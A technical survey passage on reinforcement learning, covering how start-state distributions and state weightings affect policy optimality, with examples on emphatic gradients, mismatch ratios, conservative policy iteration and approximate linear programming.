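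Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, study robot arms controlled by a general AI agent that plans the task and calls a trained policy to handle objects. They define the policy's **handoff boundary** as the set of observations from which it completes a command with probability at least 1 − ε. Policies trained on whole tasks from the initial pose tend to have a narrow boundary. When such a policy fails, the agent corrects the arm and calls the policy again from a half-finished state, which is often outside the boundary, and the policy fails again. The researchers instead trained a policy on short grasping segments from varied poses and told the agent where to hand over. Their system succeeded in 98.4 per cent of runs in randomised simulated scenes, compared with 72.0 per cent for the strongest earlier system. The two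 systems also used different underlying policies, so the starting poses may not account for the whole gain.

A coding model that takes over another model's unfinished work can solve more or fewer tasks than it would by working alone from the beginning. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 69.2 per cent of tasks when it took over from the weaker Haiku 4.5, and 79.2 per cent of the same tasks alone. Haiku solved 65.6 per cent when it took over from Opus and 54.6 per cent alone. In these takeovers, the starting state included the earlier model's transcript as well as its edited files. When Opus received only the files, its success rate rose to 72.4 per cent.

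### A start distribution that drifts

The deployment start distribution can also change while the agent is in use. Suppose the share of runs that start at the depot falls from 0.9 to 0.4 over ten months, by 0.05 a month. P is the better policy until the share drops below 5/7, between the third and fourth months, and Q is better from then on. The average share is 0.65, at which Q is better, so choosing a policy based on the average would give the wrong one for the early months.

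Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, illustrate a similar problem with three hypothetical agents that have the same average return, even though the one that performs best at the start performs worst by the end. The paper recommends tracking performance over time, although its experiments change observations and teammates instead of starting states.

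Starting states can vary on a regular schedule without counting as a shift. If robots start at the depot on weekdays and in the street at weekends, tests that cover whole weeks weight the two starting places correctly.

Much of the theory on changing environments leaves out drift in starting states. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) distinguishes abrupt switches from gradual drift, but only in dynamics and rewards. In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an adversary picks the starting state of every run, but "shift" refers only to changes in the transitions. Leaving out starting states is reasonable for an agent that can carry out any policy, since one policy is then best from every start, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to choose between P and Q.

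### A shift that the observations hide

Wibowo and colleagues give an example of a change in starting states that can't be detected from how often each observation occurs. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" with probability 0.7 in both cases, but the joint distribution of states and observations has changed completely. The probability of being on the left and seeing "left" has fallen from 0.7 to 0.

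Suppose an agent's task is to drive to the middle, and it always went the right way until its camera was mirrored and its starting states changed. Now it always goes the wrong way. The mirrored camera causes all of these failures, but a monitor that counts first observations would find no difference, because the change in starting states restores their old frequencies. This is not a start-state shift in the strict sense, because two components changed. The agent's movements can reveal the problem, since the image moves in the wrong direction when the agent moves.

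Even when the states are fully observed, a change in their frequencies isn't enough to identify its cause. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts landing heads three-quarters of the time. Somebody could have turned half of the tails into heads, or turned all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The cause doesn't affect the score of a fixed policy, because J_ρ depends only on the new frequencies, but it does matter for predicting what ρ will be next month.

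### Moving the start in a grid

Wibowo and colleagues compared the five components in one environment, a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal. They trained agents with three common algorithms: DQN, which learns action values with experience replay, and the policy gradient methods A2C and PPO, which use only recent runs. After episode 250 of 400, they changed one component and let the agents keep learning. To shift the start state, they moved the agent's starting positions from the bottom side of the grid to the right side and left the goal and obstacles in place.

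The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The top row is from shortly before the change, and the others are from the last 50 episodes.

| Component changed | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| Start distribution | Bottom side to right side | 48.4 | 80.8 | 62.4 |
| Observations | View offset by one cell along each axis | 61.2 | 65.2 | 90.0 |
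| Policy implementation | Action scores rounded | 77.2 | 78.4 | 82.8 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move at every step | 91.2 | 43.6 | 40.4 |
| Rewards | Costlier moves, smaller goal reward and collision penalty | 68.4 | 60.8 | 62.0 |

DQN had the highest success rate before the start moved and the lowest at the end. Its 50-episode success rate fell to 29.2 per cent at its lowest point and recovered only partly. A2C fell to 57.6 per cent and returned almost to its old level, while PPO fell to 33.2 per cent and regained most of the loss. The averages over all 150 later episodes (55.3 per cent for DQN, 72.4 for A2C and 59.3 for PPO) understate the drop because they are averages of a 50-episode moving average, so about a sixth of their weight falls on episodes from before the change.

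The reported recovery times are harder to interpret. They average 131 episodes for DQN, 120 for A2C and 88 for PPO, but recovery meant reaching a 90 per cent success rate, which A2C and PPO had not averaged even before the change. Runs that needed no recovery count as 0 episodes and runs that never recovered count as 150, so PPO's lower average doesn't show that it recovered faster.

A2C ranked first after the start-state shift, DQN after the changes in dynamics and rewards, and PPO after changes to the other two components. Each condition had five runs, and results varied widely between them, so the smaller gaps could be chance. DQN recovered poorly from the start-state shift but did best when the obstacles began to move. Its stored experience from the old starts might explain the poor recovery, but old experience should also have hurt it when the obstacles moved.

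The agents also kept learning, so these figures measure how they adapted, not how a finished policy performs from new starts. Moving the start didn't change the best move from any cell, because the goal and obstacles stayed where they were. But each agent saw only a small window around itself, so cells with different best moves could look the same to it.

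## When the weighting changes which policy is best

In the grid experiment, two cells could look the same to the agent but require different moves. The agent then has to compromise, and the state weighting determines which cell it gets right. If an agent can tell every state apart, it may not have to compromise, and the start distribution can then change a lot between training and deployment without changing which policy is best.

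### Why one policy can be best from every state

Take a problem with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a policy π that picks one action in each state. As before, q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Suppose some action in some state has a q_π higher than v_π(s). Switch to that action in that state and leave every other state alone. Call the result π′. Wherever the agent is, following π′ for one step and then π is at least as good as following π throughout. Applying this at one step after another gives

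v_π(s) ≤ E_π′[R₁ + γv_π(S₁)] ≤ E_π′[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²v_π(S₂)] ≤ … ≤ v_π′(s).

The switch raises the value in at least one state and lowers it in none. There are finitely many such policies, and this procedure never returns to an earlier one, so it must stop. Chan and colleagues describe the standard version, policy iteration, which improves all states in each round. When no switch helps any more, the inequalities run the other way for every rival policy π″:

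v_π(s) ≥ E_π″[R₁ + γv_π(S₁)] ≥ … ≥ v_π″(s).

The final policy, π*, therefore has the highest possible value in every state. Like R against P and Q, it scores at least as high as any other policy under every weighting. If the weighting gives every state some weight (**full support**), another policy can tie with π* only by matching its value in every state, so all full-support weightings select the same optimal policies. If a team trains on a full-support μ and finds an optimal policy, that policy is also optimal under any deployment weighting ρ.

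The argument depends on being able to change the policy in one state without having to change it in others. It fails when a small policy class, identical observations or a shared budget ties states together. It also assumes that training runs to the end and that no state has zero weight. The argument still holds when an algorithm adds a bonus for randomness in each state, as many do, because the bonus works like an extra reward and the policy can still be improved state by state.

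### Two rooms that look the same

Suppose a run starts in room A or room B and lasts one move. In room A, "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0. In room B, "left" earns 0 and "right" earns 2. The rooms look identical to the agent, so it must act the same way in both. This is an example of **state aliasing**, in which the agent's inputs or function class force it to act the same way in states where different actions are best.

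If room A has weight w, the scores are

J(left) = w  
J(right) = 2(1 − w),

and "left" is better only when w is above 2/3. Suppose that 80 per cent of training runs start in room A but only 20 per cent of deployment runs do. In training, "left" earns 0.8 and "right" earns 0.4, so a perfect optimiser picks "left". In deployment, "left" earns 0.2, where "right" would earn 1.6. More training from the same starts would only make the agent more certain to go left.

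Choosing at random doesn't raise the average. If the agent goes left with probability p, its score is pw + 2(1 − p)(1 − w). This is linear in p, so the best policy is either always going left or always going right, except at w = 2/3, where every p gives the same score. An agent that could tell the rooms apart would go left in A and right in B, scoring 1.2 in training and 1.8 in deployment, the best possible in both.

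The remedy depends on why the policy fails to treat the two rooms differently. A larger network can fix the problem when the policy's inputs distinguish the rooms but it has too few parameters to act on the difference, but not when the camera shows the same picture in both rooms.

### What memory can and cannot fix

An agent with memory can sometimes distinguish aliased states, which look identical, by how it reached them. It has no history on the first step of a run, so aliasing is hardest to remove in the starting states.

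Consider a corridor of three cells with the goal in the middle. The agent starts at the west or the east end, which look the same. Moving away from the goal means hitting a wall and staying put. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, and γ = 0.9. An agent without memory moves east with some fixed probability p at both ends, so its values are

v(west end) = p / (0.1 + 0.9p)  
v(east end) = (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p).

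Always going east gives 1 from the west end and 0 from the east end, where the agent pushes against the wall forever. Tossing a coin to choose each move gives about 0.91 from either end. Randomness helps here, unlike in the two rooms, because a failed move wastes only a step.

The best p still depends on the weighting. It is about 0.70 when 80 per cent of runs start in the west and about 0.30 when 20 per cent do. An agent tuned for the first case and deployed in the second scores 0.84, compared with 0.93 for one tuned for the second.

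With memory, the agent can try east and then, if it hasn't reached the goal, go west. This policy has a value of 1 from the west end and 0.9 from the east end. The weighting now determines only which direction to try first, and the same shift in starts lowers the average value by 0.06 (0.92 instead of 0.98). The weighting still matters, though less, because before the agent moves, the start distribution is its best evidence about where it is. A training curriculum that changes how often hidden features of the environment occur alters this evidence in the same way.

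### A budget shared between states

The best policy can depend on the weighting even when the agent observes everything and can carry out any policy. Suppose the delivery robot can take a toll road that saves 3 minutes on runs starting at the depot and 5 minutes on runs starting on the side street. The company allows an average of 0.5 tolls per run.

If 80 per cent of runs start at the depot, the robot should always take the toll road when it starts from the street, where the toll road saves more time. That uses 0.2 tolls per run on average and leaves 0.3, enough for 37.5 per cent of the runs from the depot. If only 20 per cent of runs start at the depot, the robot should pay the toll on 62.5 per cent of street runs and never on depot runs.

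Each of these policies is optimal for its own start distribution. If the company deploys the first policy where 80 per cent of runs start in the street, the robot spends 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.875 tolls per run. It delivers faster than the best permitted policy, but it exceeds the budget by 75 per cent.

The earlier argument fails because a toll paid in one place is no longer available in another, so the robot can't improve its policy in each state separately. If the company instead set a limit of 0.5 tolls per run on average for each starting place, the best policy would be to pay on half the runs from each place, whatever the weighting.

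### Unfinished training and states without weight

Even when the weighting can't change which policy is best, it can change which policy a team has when training stops. Suppose two states, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, have separate parameters, and the right action has the same advantage in both. The agent starts by choosing that action half the time in each state, and training uses gradient ascent in small steps on the action's log-odds. When the action's probability reaches 95 per cent in the common state, it is only 66 per cent in the rare one. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 52 per cent in the rare state at the same point. Longer training would bring all these probabilities close to 100 per cent.

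Theoretical results for larger problems are similar. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* that learning algorithms often start from one distribution while the policy is evaluated on another. For ordinary gradient ascent, they list an upper bound on the number of iterations that grows with the square of each of two limits on distribution mismatch. Their own method adds a regularising term to the objective and halves its strength in stages, which makes the bound proportional to one of the limits instead of its square. Training may need far fewer iterations than either bound.

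A state with zero weight is a different problem, because longer training may never fix it. A policy that is optimal under μ must act optimally in every state it reaches from μ's starting states, since a mistake there would lower the score, but it can do anything in other states. For instance, if every run starts at the depot, policy P ties with R however badly P does in the street. A learned policy that is optimal under μ is therefore also optimal from a new starting state if it already passes through that state, but otherwise it may not be.

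### From weights in the score to weights in the update

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy more strongly in some states than in others. When states share parameters, it is generally wrong to use the score's weights for these adjustments.

Take the weighted-excursions objective, J_i(π) = Σ_s d_b(s) i(s) v_π(s), where b is the behaviour policy and i is the interest. A state's value is the average of its action values, v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) q_π(s, a). By the product rule, its gradient has two parts:

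∇v_π(s) = Σ_a q_π(s, a) ∇π(a|s) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇q_π(s, a).

Call the first part g(s). It is the effect of choosing differently in s while the action values stay fixed. The second part arises because a change in the parameters also changes what the agent does later. Rewards and transitions don't depend on the parameters, so only the values of later states contribute to it:

∇v_π(s) = g(s) + γ Σ_s′ p_π(s′|s) ∇v_π(s′).

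Substituting this equation into itself repeatedly replaces each later gradient with a local effect g, discounted by how many steps away it is. Adding up over the weighted states and collecting the terms for each g(s) gives

∇J_i = Σ_s m(s) g(s), where m(s′) = d_b(s′) i(s′) + γ Σ_s m(s) p_π(s′|s).

The values m(s) are the **emphatic weightings**. A state's emphasis is its own weight in the score plus the discounted emphasis of the states that lead to it under π. Equivalently, m(s) is the discounted number of visits the agent would make to s if its starting states were drawn from the score's weighting and it then followed π. With the start-state objective, m is the discounted visitation distribution of the ordinary policy gradient, up to a constant factor.

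Imani and colleagues proved this theorem for general differentiable policies in 2018. OffPAC, the off-policy method of Degris and colleagues, uses d_b(s) in place of m(s). This drops the second part of the product rule, which is hard to compute, and leaves a **semi-gradient**. The original justification for OffPAC turned out to hold only when every state has its own parameters.

Estimating m from old data is difficult. One method keeps a running total F, which at each step becomes

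F_t = i_t + γ · [π(A_{t−1}|S_{t−1}) / b(A_{t−1}|S_{t−1})] · F_{t−1}.

The ratios correct for the difference between the two policies, and they multiply along the run. If π takes an action with probability 0.9 and b takes it with probability 0.25, each such step multiplies the product by 3.6. Ten such steps in a row multiply it by about 366,000 before discounting, so a few unusual runs can dominate the updates. Graves and colleagues therefore also train a function to predict the emphasis directly. Its predictions are less noisy but can be biased.

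### A three-state counterexample

Graves and colleagues show what the semi-gradient can do in a problem with three states, a hall and two rooms. From the hall, "left" leads to room 1 and "right" leads to room 2, with no reward. In room 1, "left" earns 2 and "right" earns nothing. In room 2, "left" earns nothing and "right" earns 1. Either action in a room ends the run, and there is no discounting within a run. The agent can tell the hall from the rooms but can't tell the two rooms apart.

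The behaviour policy goes left a quarter of the time everywhere, so 0.5 of its visits are to the hall, 0.125 to room 1 and 0.375 to room 2. With an interest of 1 everywhere, these fractions are the weights in the score. Always going left scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.125 × 2 = 1.25, the highest possible score. Always going right scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.875.

The agent starts close to the best policy, going left with probability 0.9 in every state, which scores about 1.08. These are the weights that the two methods give each state at that point:

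| Method | Hall | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient (d_b) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Full gradient (m) | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.425 |

In the rooms, the update moves the agent towards "left" in proportion to 2 × (weight of room 1) − 1 × (weight of room 2). The semi-gradient gives 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so the agent goes left less often, while the full gradient gives 1.15 − 0.425 = 0.725, so it goes left more often.

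The difference comes from the hall, which has half the weight in the score. The agent now goes from the hall to room 1 in 90 per cent of runs, so the hall's value depends mostly on what happens in room 1. The semi-gradient leaves this out and uses only how often the *old* policy visited each room. As the agent goes left less often in the rooms, room 1 becomes less valuable. Once the probability of going left falls below 1/3, going right from the hall is better too, and the agent ends up going right everywhere.

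Graves and colleagues trained agents with both updates, using exact action values to rule out estimation error. Averaged over 30 runs, the semi-gradient lowered the score from its near-optimal start, while the full gradient raised it. They also proved that the semi-gradient doesn't settle at any point where the full gradient of the score is zero. The proof adds a bonus for randomness, which can be arbitrarily small, and holds for every value of the bonus except one.

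The failure also shows in the score that the semi-gradient would be improving if it were a true gradient. At the agent's starting policy, that score gives the hall a weight of 0.5, room 2 a weight of 0.325 and room 1 a weight of −0.325. The negative weight means that lowering the value of room 1 raises the score. These implied weights change as the policy changes, so they don't define a fixed objective.

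The full gradient doesn't guarantee the best policy either. If training starts with the agent going left with probability 0.25 in the hall and 0.2 in the rooms, the full gradient also leads it to go right everywhere. Always going right is a local optimum, because no small change improves on it.

### How much emphasis is enough

Because estimates of m are noisy, Graves and colleagues let the user blend the two weightings. The parameter β is the share of the full emphatic weighting, so β = 0 gives the semi-gradient and β = 1 gives the full gradient. In the three-state problem, starting from equal probabilities, β = 0.5 was enough to reach the best policy. With β = 0.25, the agent chose the better action in the rooms most of the time.

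The formula for m shows why a modest share can work. Once the agent reliably goes left from the hall, the push in the rooms is proportional to β − 0.125, so any share β above 0.125 favours the right action. The paper's suggested default of 0.1 is slightly too low for this problem.

The advantage of the full weighting was less clear in larger tests. In a version with 11 states and longer runs, larger values of β gave better policies, but agents using the running total F did clearly worse than those using exact emphatic weightings. In a version with continuous actions, agents using F did no better than a standard semi-gradient method, although exact weightings helped.

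Graves and colleagues also built a test around aliasing, where different states look the same to the agent. The agent starts in a hallway that leads to two rooms with identical interiors and hidden goals. It sees only the 3-by-3 patch of squares in front of it, so it cannot tell the rooms apart by their interiors. The best goal is worth 1 in the north-east room and 0.5 in the south-east room, and the two goals are in different corners. The behaviour policy favours the south-east room. Learning the emphasis directly, with interest only in the starting state, did as well as or better than the other methods in most comparisons. But when the researchers scored policies from the starting state, OffPAC learned faster at first with one of the two value estimators, and its final policy was about as good.

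Weighting training to match the test can produce a worse policy than a mismatched weighting that gives the agent more to learn from. In a task where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, agents trained with interest only in starting states did much worse than agents trained with equal interest everywhere, even when the test began from the starting state. The random behaviour policy produced very long runs, in which the updates based on F shrank almost to nothing. In the test with identical rooms, however, start-state interest did at least as well as equal interest.

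### When the weighting stops mattering

The full gradient is Σ_s m(s) g(s), and the semi-gradient replaces m(s) with d_b(s). If a policy's local gradient g(s) is zero in every state, the sum is zero under any weighting, so the policy is a stationary point whatever the weighting. Graves and colleagues state this as a proposition and call the property the **strong growth condition**, a name they borrow from optimisation theory. If every state has its own parameters and all the weights are non-zero, the condition holds at every stationary point, because contributions from different states can't cancel.

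The local gradients in rooms A and B point in opposite directions, so they can cancel. The agent can't follow both, and the weighting determines which one it follows.

The proposition concerns stationary points, not the quality of the policy. Most policies with discrete actions compute their probabilities with a softmax function, so g(s) shrinks towards zero as the probability of one action approaches 1, whether or not that action is the best one. If the agent goes left with probability 0.99 in rooms A and B, the local gradients with respect to the log-odds of "left" are only 0.0099 and −0.0198, although "left" earns nothing in room B. An engineer who wants to know whether the weighting matters should therefore check how far the best action value exceeds the policy's value in each state, a gap of 1.98 in room B.

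Large neural networks may come close to meeting the condition. Chan and colleagues note that if a network can represent the target policy in every state, the weighting hardly matters as long as it is positive. They suggest that this may partly explain why algorithms work reasonably well in practice with whatever weighting the stored experience has. Graves and colleagues offer a similar explanation for OffPAC's success. Both explanations are conjectures about trained networks, and Chan and colleagues call the choice of weighting an important open question.

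Making the network larger removes only one of the obstacles. A network with enough parameters can treat any two distinguishable states differently, so the function class no longer causes aliasing. But it still can't separate states with the same input and history, and a shared budget still applies. Training also may not find the best policy even if the network can represent it, especially in states that contribute one update in a thousand. In states that never occur in training, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises from other states, and therefore on which states it was trained on.

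A training update also changes a network's policy in many states at once, and may bring it closer to its target in some states and further from it in others. Chan and colleagues prove that, for one common measure of this distance and a score that includes a bonus for randomness, the start-state score rises exactly when the distance falls on average over the states that the *new* policy visits. Those states depend on where runs begin, so the same update can improve the policy from μ's starting states and make it worse from ρ's, even in a network large enough to represent a policy that is best from both.

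## How much performance can be lost when the weighting is wrong

A policy that scores close to the best possible under μ can fall much further short under ρ. How much further depends on how much weight ρ puts on states that have almost none under μ.

### From the loss in training to the loss in use

Suppose that the agent can carry out any policy, so that some policy π* is best from every state. Write v* for its value, and Δ(s) = v*(s) − v_π(s) for the gap between the best value and that of the trained policy. This gap is never negative, so

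J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) = Σ_s ρ(s) Δ(s)  
= Σ_s [ρ(s)/μ(s)] μ(s) Δ(s)  
≤ C · [J_μ(π*) − J_μ(π)], where C = max_s ρ(s)/μ(s).

C is the **mismatch ratio**, and the loss in use is at most C times the loss in training.

If a state has weight 0.01 in training and 0.5 in use, and the other states keep their relative weights, then C is 50, and a policy that loses 0.02 in training can lose as much as 1.0 in use. This happens if the policy is 2 points below the best value in that state and perfect everywhere else. A policy that is 0.02 below the best value in every state also loses 0.02 in training, but it loses only 0.02 in use.

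For the delivery robot, policy R is the best available and C is 6, the ratio for the side street. Policy P scores 0.5 points below R in the tests, so the bound on its loss in use is 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 points. P does lose 3.0, because it does worse than R only on the side street. Policy Q scores 1.8 points below R in the tests, so its bound is 10.8, but it loses only 0.8 in use. An engineer who picked the policy with the smaller bound would pick P, even though Q performs better in use.

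Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, points out that the ratio is asymmetric. Training the robot on its deployment starts and using it from the test starts would give a ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 instead of 6. When ρ includes states that μ does not, the ratio is infinite, but one can still bound the loss by treating the new states separately. If 5 per cent of deployment runs start in an alley absent from the tests, and the policy is at most 20 points below the best value there, the alley adds at most 1 point to the loss.

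### Why the bound needs the best possible policy

The argument fails if we compare a policy only with the best one in a limited class. Suppose the robot can only follow P or Q. P is the better of the two in the tests, so its test loss within this class is zero, and 6 times that loss is also zero. Yet in use P scores 2.2 points less than Q.

Multiplying the training loss by C gives a valid bound only when no gap is negative. The gap v_Q − v_P is −2 at the depot, so the bound is invalid in that example. State aliasing breaks the bound in the same way, as with the two rooms that look identical to the agent.

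A weaker guarantee still holds. P can't fall further short of Q than it does of R, the best policy of all, so in use it falls short of Q by at most 6 × 0.5 = 3.0. But the 0.5 is now a shortfall that training can't remove, since P is already the best policy in the class for the tests. The mismatch ratio multiplies this shortfall along with any error from unfinished training.

### The performance difference lemma

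The simple bound starts from a known loss under μ. A learning algorithm usually has more local information: estimates of whether another action would be better in the states it has visited. The **advantage** of an action,

A_π(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − v_π(s),

is the expected gain from taking action a once in state s and then going back to π. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these one-step gains add up exactly to the difference between two policies. Write d_{π,ρ}(s) for the discounted visitation distribution of π when its runs start from ρ. The **performance difference lemma** is then

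J_ρ(π′) − J_ρ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_{π′,ρ}(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A_π(s, a).

To prove it, follow π′ from the start and add up

γᵗ [R_{t+1} + γv_π(S_{t+1}) − v_π(S_t)]

over all steps t. Each later value v_π appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains is the return of π′ minus v_π at the starting state. The expected size of each bracket is the average advantage of the action that π′ takes, and adding these up gives the lemma.

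The pump from the discussion of discounting is a simple case. Let γ = 0.9 and let every run start cold. The policy "never run" has a value of zero in both states, so relative to that policy, the advantage of running is just its immediate reward: −0.75 when the pump is off and +0.25 when it is on. The policy "always run" meets the "off" state once and is in the "on" state from then on, so its lead is

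−0.75 + 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.75 + 2.25 = 1.5.

The lemma weights advantages by how often the *new* policy visits each state, but an agent that follows "never run" collects data only in the "off" state. Weighting the advantages by that agent's visits would make "always run" appear 7.5 points worse, when it is 1.5 points better. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch, and it arises here even though the training and deployment starts are identical.

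The mismatch also makes learning slow. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states in which two actions lead left and one leads right, towards the goal. In a row of length n, an agent that acts at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which is more than 10¹⁵ steps for n = 50. Until it gets there, a gradient estimated from its own runs is zero. In another of their examples, with only two states, the agent started out spending 0.2 of its time in the state it needed to learn about, and ordinary gradient ascent at first reduced that share to as little as 10⁻⁷.

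### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's remedy changes where training begins. They assume that the agent can restart at any time from a state drawn from a **restart distribution** μ. This assumption is stronger than having only a single uninterrupted run, but weaker than knowing all the transition probabilities. If μ covers the state space well, the agent gets data about states it would rarely reach by itself.

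Their algorithm, **conservative policy iteration**, repeats four steps:

1. Start runs from μ and follow the current policy π.
2. Look for a policy π′ with a high average advantage over the states that π visits on those runs.
3. Stop if this average advantage is too small.
4. Otherwise, switch to a mixture that follows π′ with a small probability α and π with probability 1 − α.

The small α makes the algorithm conservative. The algorithm measures the average advantage of π′ in the states that π visits, and switching completely to π′ could take the agent to states where π′ is worse than π. With a small α, the agent still visits much the same states, so the measured advantage remains a good guide to how performance will change.

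The guarantee uses values scaled by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R. If the average advantage is 𝔸, setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) raises the score under μ by at least 𝔸²/(8R). For R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The steps are small, but every one improves the score with high probability. If the search in step 2 always comes within ε of the highest possible average advantage, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² rounds, whatever μ is.

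Suppose half of the pump's restarts find it already on. Under the policy "never run", the pump is then in the "on" state for 5 per cent of the discounted time, so keeping it running has an average advantage of 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. If ε is small enough for the algorithm to detect this advantage, the algorithm begins to leave a running pump on, which makes the "on" state more valuable. Once the policy keeps a running pump on with probability above 5/6, starting it from cold is worthwhile too. With cold starts only, the algorithm would have stopped at "never run".

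μ doesn't affect the limit on the number of rounds, but it does affect how good the final policy is. When the algorithm stops, the highest possible average advantage is below 2ε, and

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)² · max_s d_{π*,ρ}(s)/μ(s).

The proof reuses the reweighting argument. In every state, the best action has an advantage of at least zero, because π's own actions have an average advantage of zero. The average of this best advantage over the states that π* visits in use is therefore at most its average over the states that π visits in training, multiplied by the largest ratio of the first distribution to the second. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the performance difference lemma. The other arises because π starts in a restart state drawn from μ, so it spends at least (1 − γ)μ(s) of its discounted time in each state s.

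This ratio compares μ with the optimal policy's *visits*, not with the deployment starts. Setting μ equal to ρ makes C equal to 1, but the visitation ratio can still be infinite, as it is for the pump with cold starts only. With half of the restarts in each state, the visitation ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For "never run", whose highest average advantage is 0.0125, the theorem bounds the loss at 0.0125/0.01 × 1.8 = 2.25 points, while the true loss is 1.5.

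### What a uniform restart buys

If μ gives each of N states a weight of 1/N, the visitation ratio is at most N, and it comes close to N when the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state. If a delivery robot's map has 10,000 locations and the best policy divides its time equally among 20 of them, the ratio is (1/20)/(1/10,000) = 500. If the state description also included ten on-off switches that were always off in deployment, a uniform restart would set them at random, and the ratio would rise 1,024-fold to 512,000. If the switches instead varied at random during deployment, the ratio would stay at 500. Kakade and Langford conclude that optimal policies are easier to learn if they visit a large part of the state space, and suggest choosing μ using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy goes.

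Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, considers this a mild requirement, because the ratio is 1 if μ matches the optimal policy's visits exactly, and an expert should be able to estimate where a good policy spends its time. Direct policy iteration, a related algorithm that switches completely to each new policy, has a guarantee that depends on where *any* sequence of policies could take the agent. Scherrer gives an example in which no restart distribution makes that guarantee finite. Conservative policy iteration has the better guarantee but may need a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², while direct policy iteration needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Scherrer proposes a third algorithm that uses a different policy at each step of a run, which gives it the faster rate and a guarantee similar to that of conservative policy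 iteration.

Kakade and Langford also suggest mixing the deployment starts into the restarts, with share β for ρ and 1 − β for μ, so that the score under ρ can improve during training. The mixture also limits both ratios. A start's deployment weight is at most 1/β times its training weight, and the visitation ratio grows by at most a factor of 1/(1 − β). An equal mixture therefore keeps C at 2 or below and at most doubles the visitation ratio.

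A large mismatch ratio in a bound doesn't prove that the loss is large. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies a family of methods that improve the policy in every state at each round, using exact action values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's value after k rounds is within 2γᵏ/(1 − γ) of the best value from every starting state. At γ = 0.9, that is about 0.0005 after 100 rounds. Xiao's earlier guarantee for the same family contained a mismatch ratio, which Johnson and colleagues removed with a proof that doesn't use the performance difference lemma. When these methods have to estimate action values from samples, they need data from every state, so the number of samples grows with the number of states.

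### Choosing state-relevance weights

Operations researchers encountered the same problem in **approximate linear programming**, a method for problems with too many states to list, such as managing queues. It works with costs instead of rewards. Let L*(s) be the lowest achievable expected discounted cost from state s. One can find it by choosing numbers L(s) that maximise

Σ_s c(s) L(s), subject to L(s) ≤ cost(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) L(s′) for every state and action.

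The positive numbers c(s) are the **state-relevance weights**. Any L that meets the constraints is at most L* in every state, and L* also meets them, so L* is the solution whatever the weights are. Similarly, when the agent can carry out any policy, one policy is best under every weighting.

With a huge number of states, analysts replace L(s) by a combination of a few fixed functions, such as the length of a queue and its square. Changing one coefficient then changes the estimate in many states at once, and the weights begin to matter. MIT's *Lecture Note 16* (2004) shows that the program now minimises the error L*(s) − L(s), averaged with the weights c. Analysts then use the policy that picks the cheapest-looking action according to the estimate. If u is this policy, its extra cost from the deployment starts is at most

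1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_{u,ρ}(s) [L*(s) − L(s)].

The errors that matter are in the states that u visits. De Farias and Van Roy, who analysed the method in 2003, therefore recommended weights that approximate those visits. But u depends on the estimate, which depends on the weights. In *How to Choose the State Relevance Weight of the Approximate Linear Program?*, Le Tallec and Weber tried to solve this problem by repeatedly solving the program, computing where the resulting policy goes, and using those visits as the next weights. They could not show that this process converges, since a tiny change in the weights can change which action the policy chooses. De Farias and Weber later proved, in *Choosing the Cost Vector of the Linear Programming Approach*, that weights with a good performance guarantee exist.

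Giving every state a weight of 1 avoids the circularity, but the resulting guarantee contains a sum over all states and is very loose for large problems. Good weights alone are also not enough, because the constraints apply in every state. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2009), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*, note that constraints from rarely visited states can distort the whole estimate. They allow small violations of the constraints, and their Tetris controllers outperformed the standard method's by an order of magnitude.

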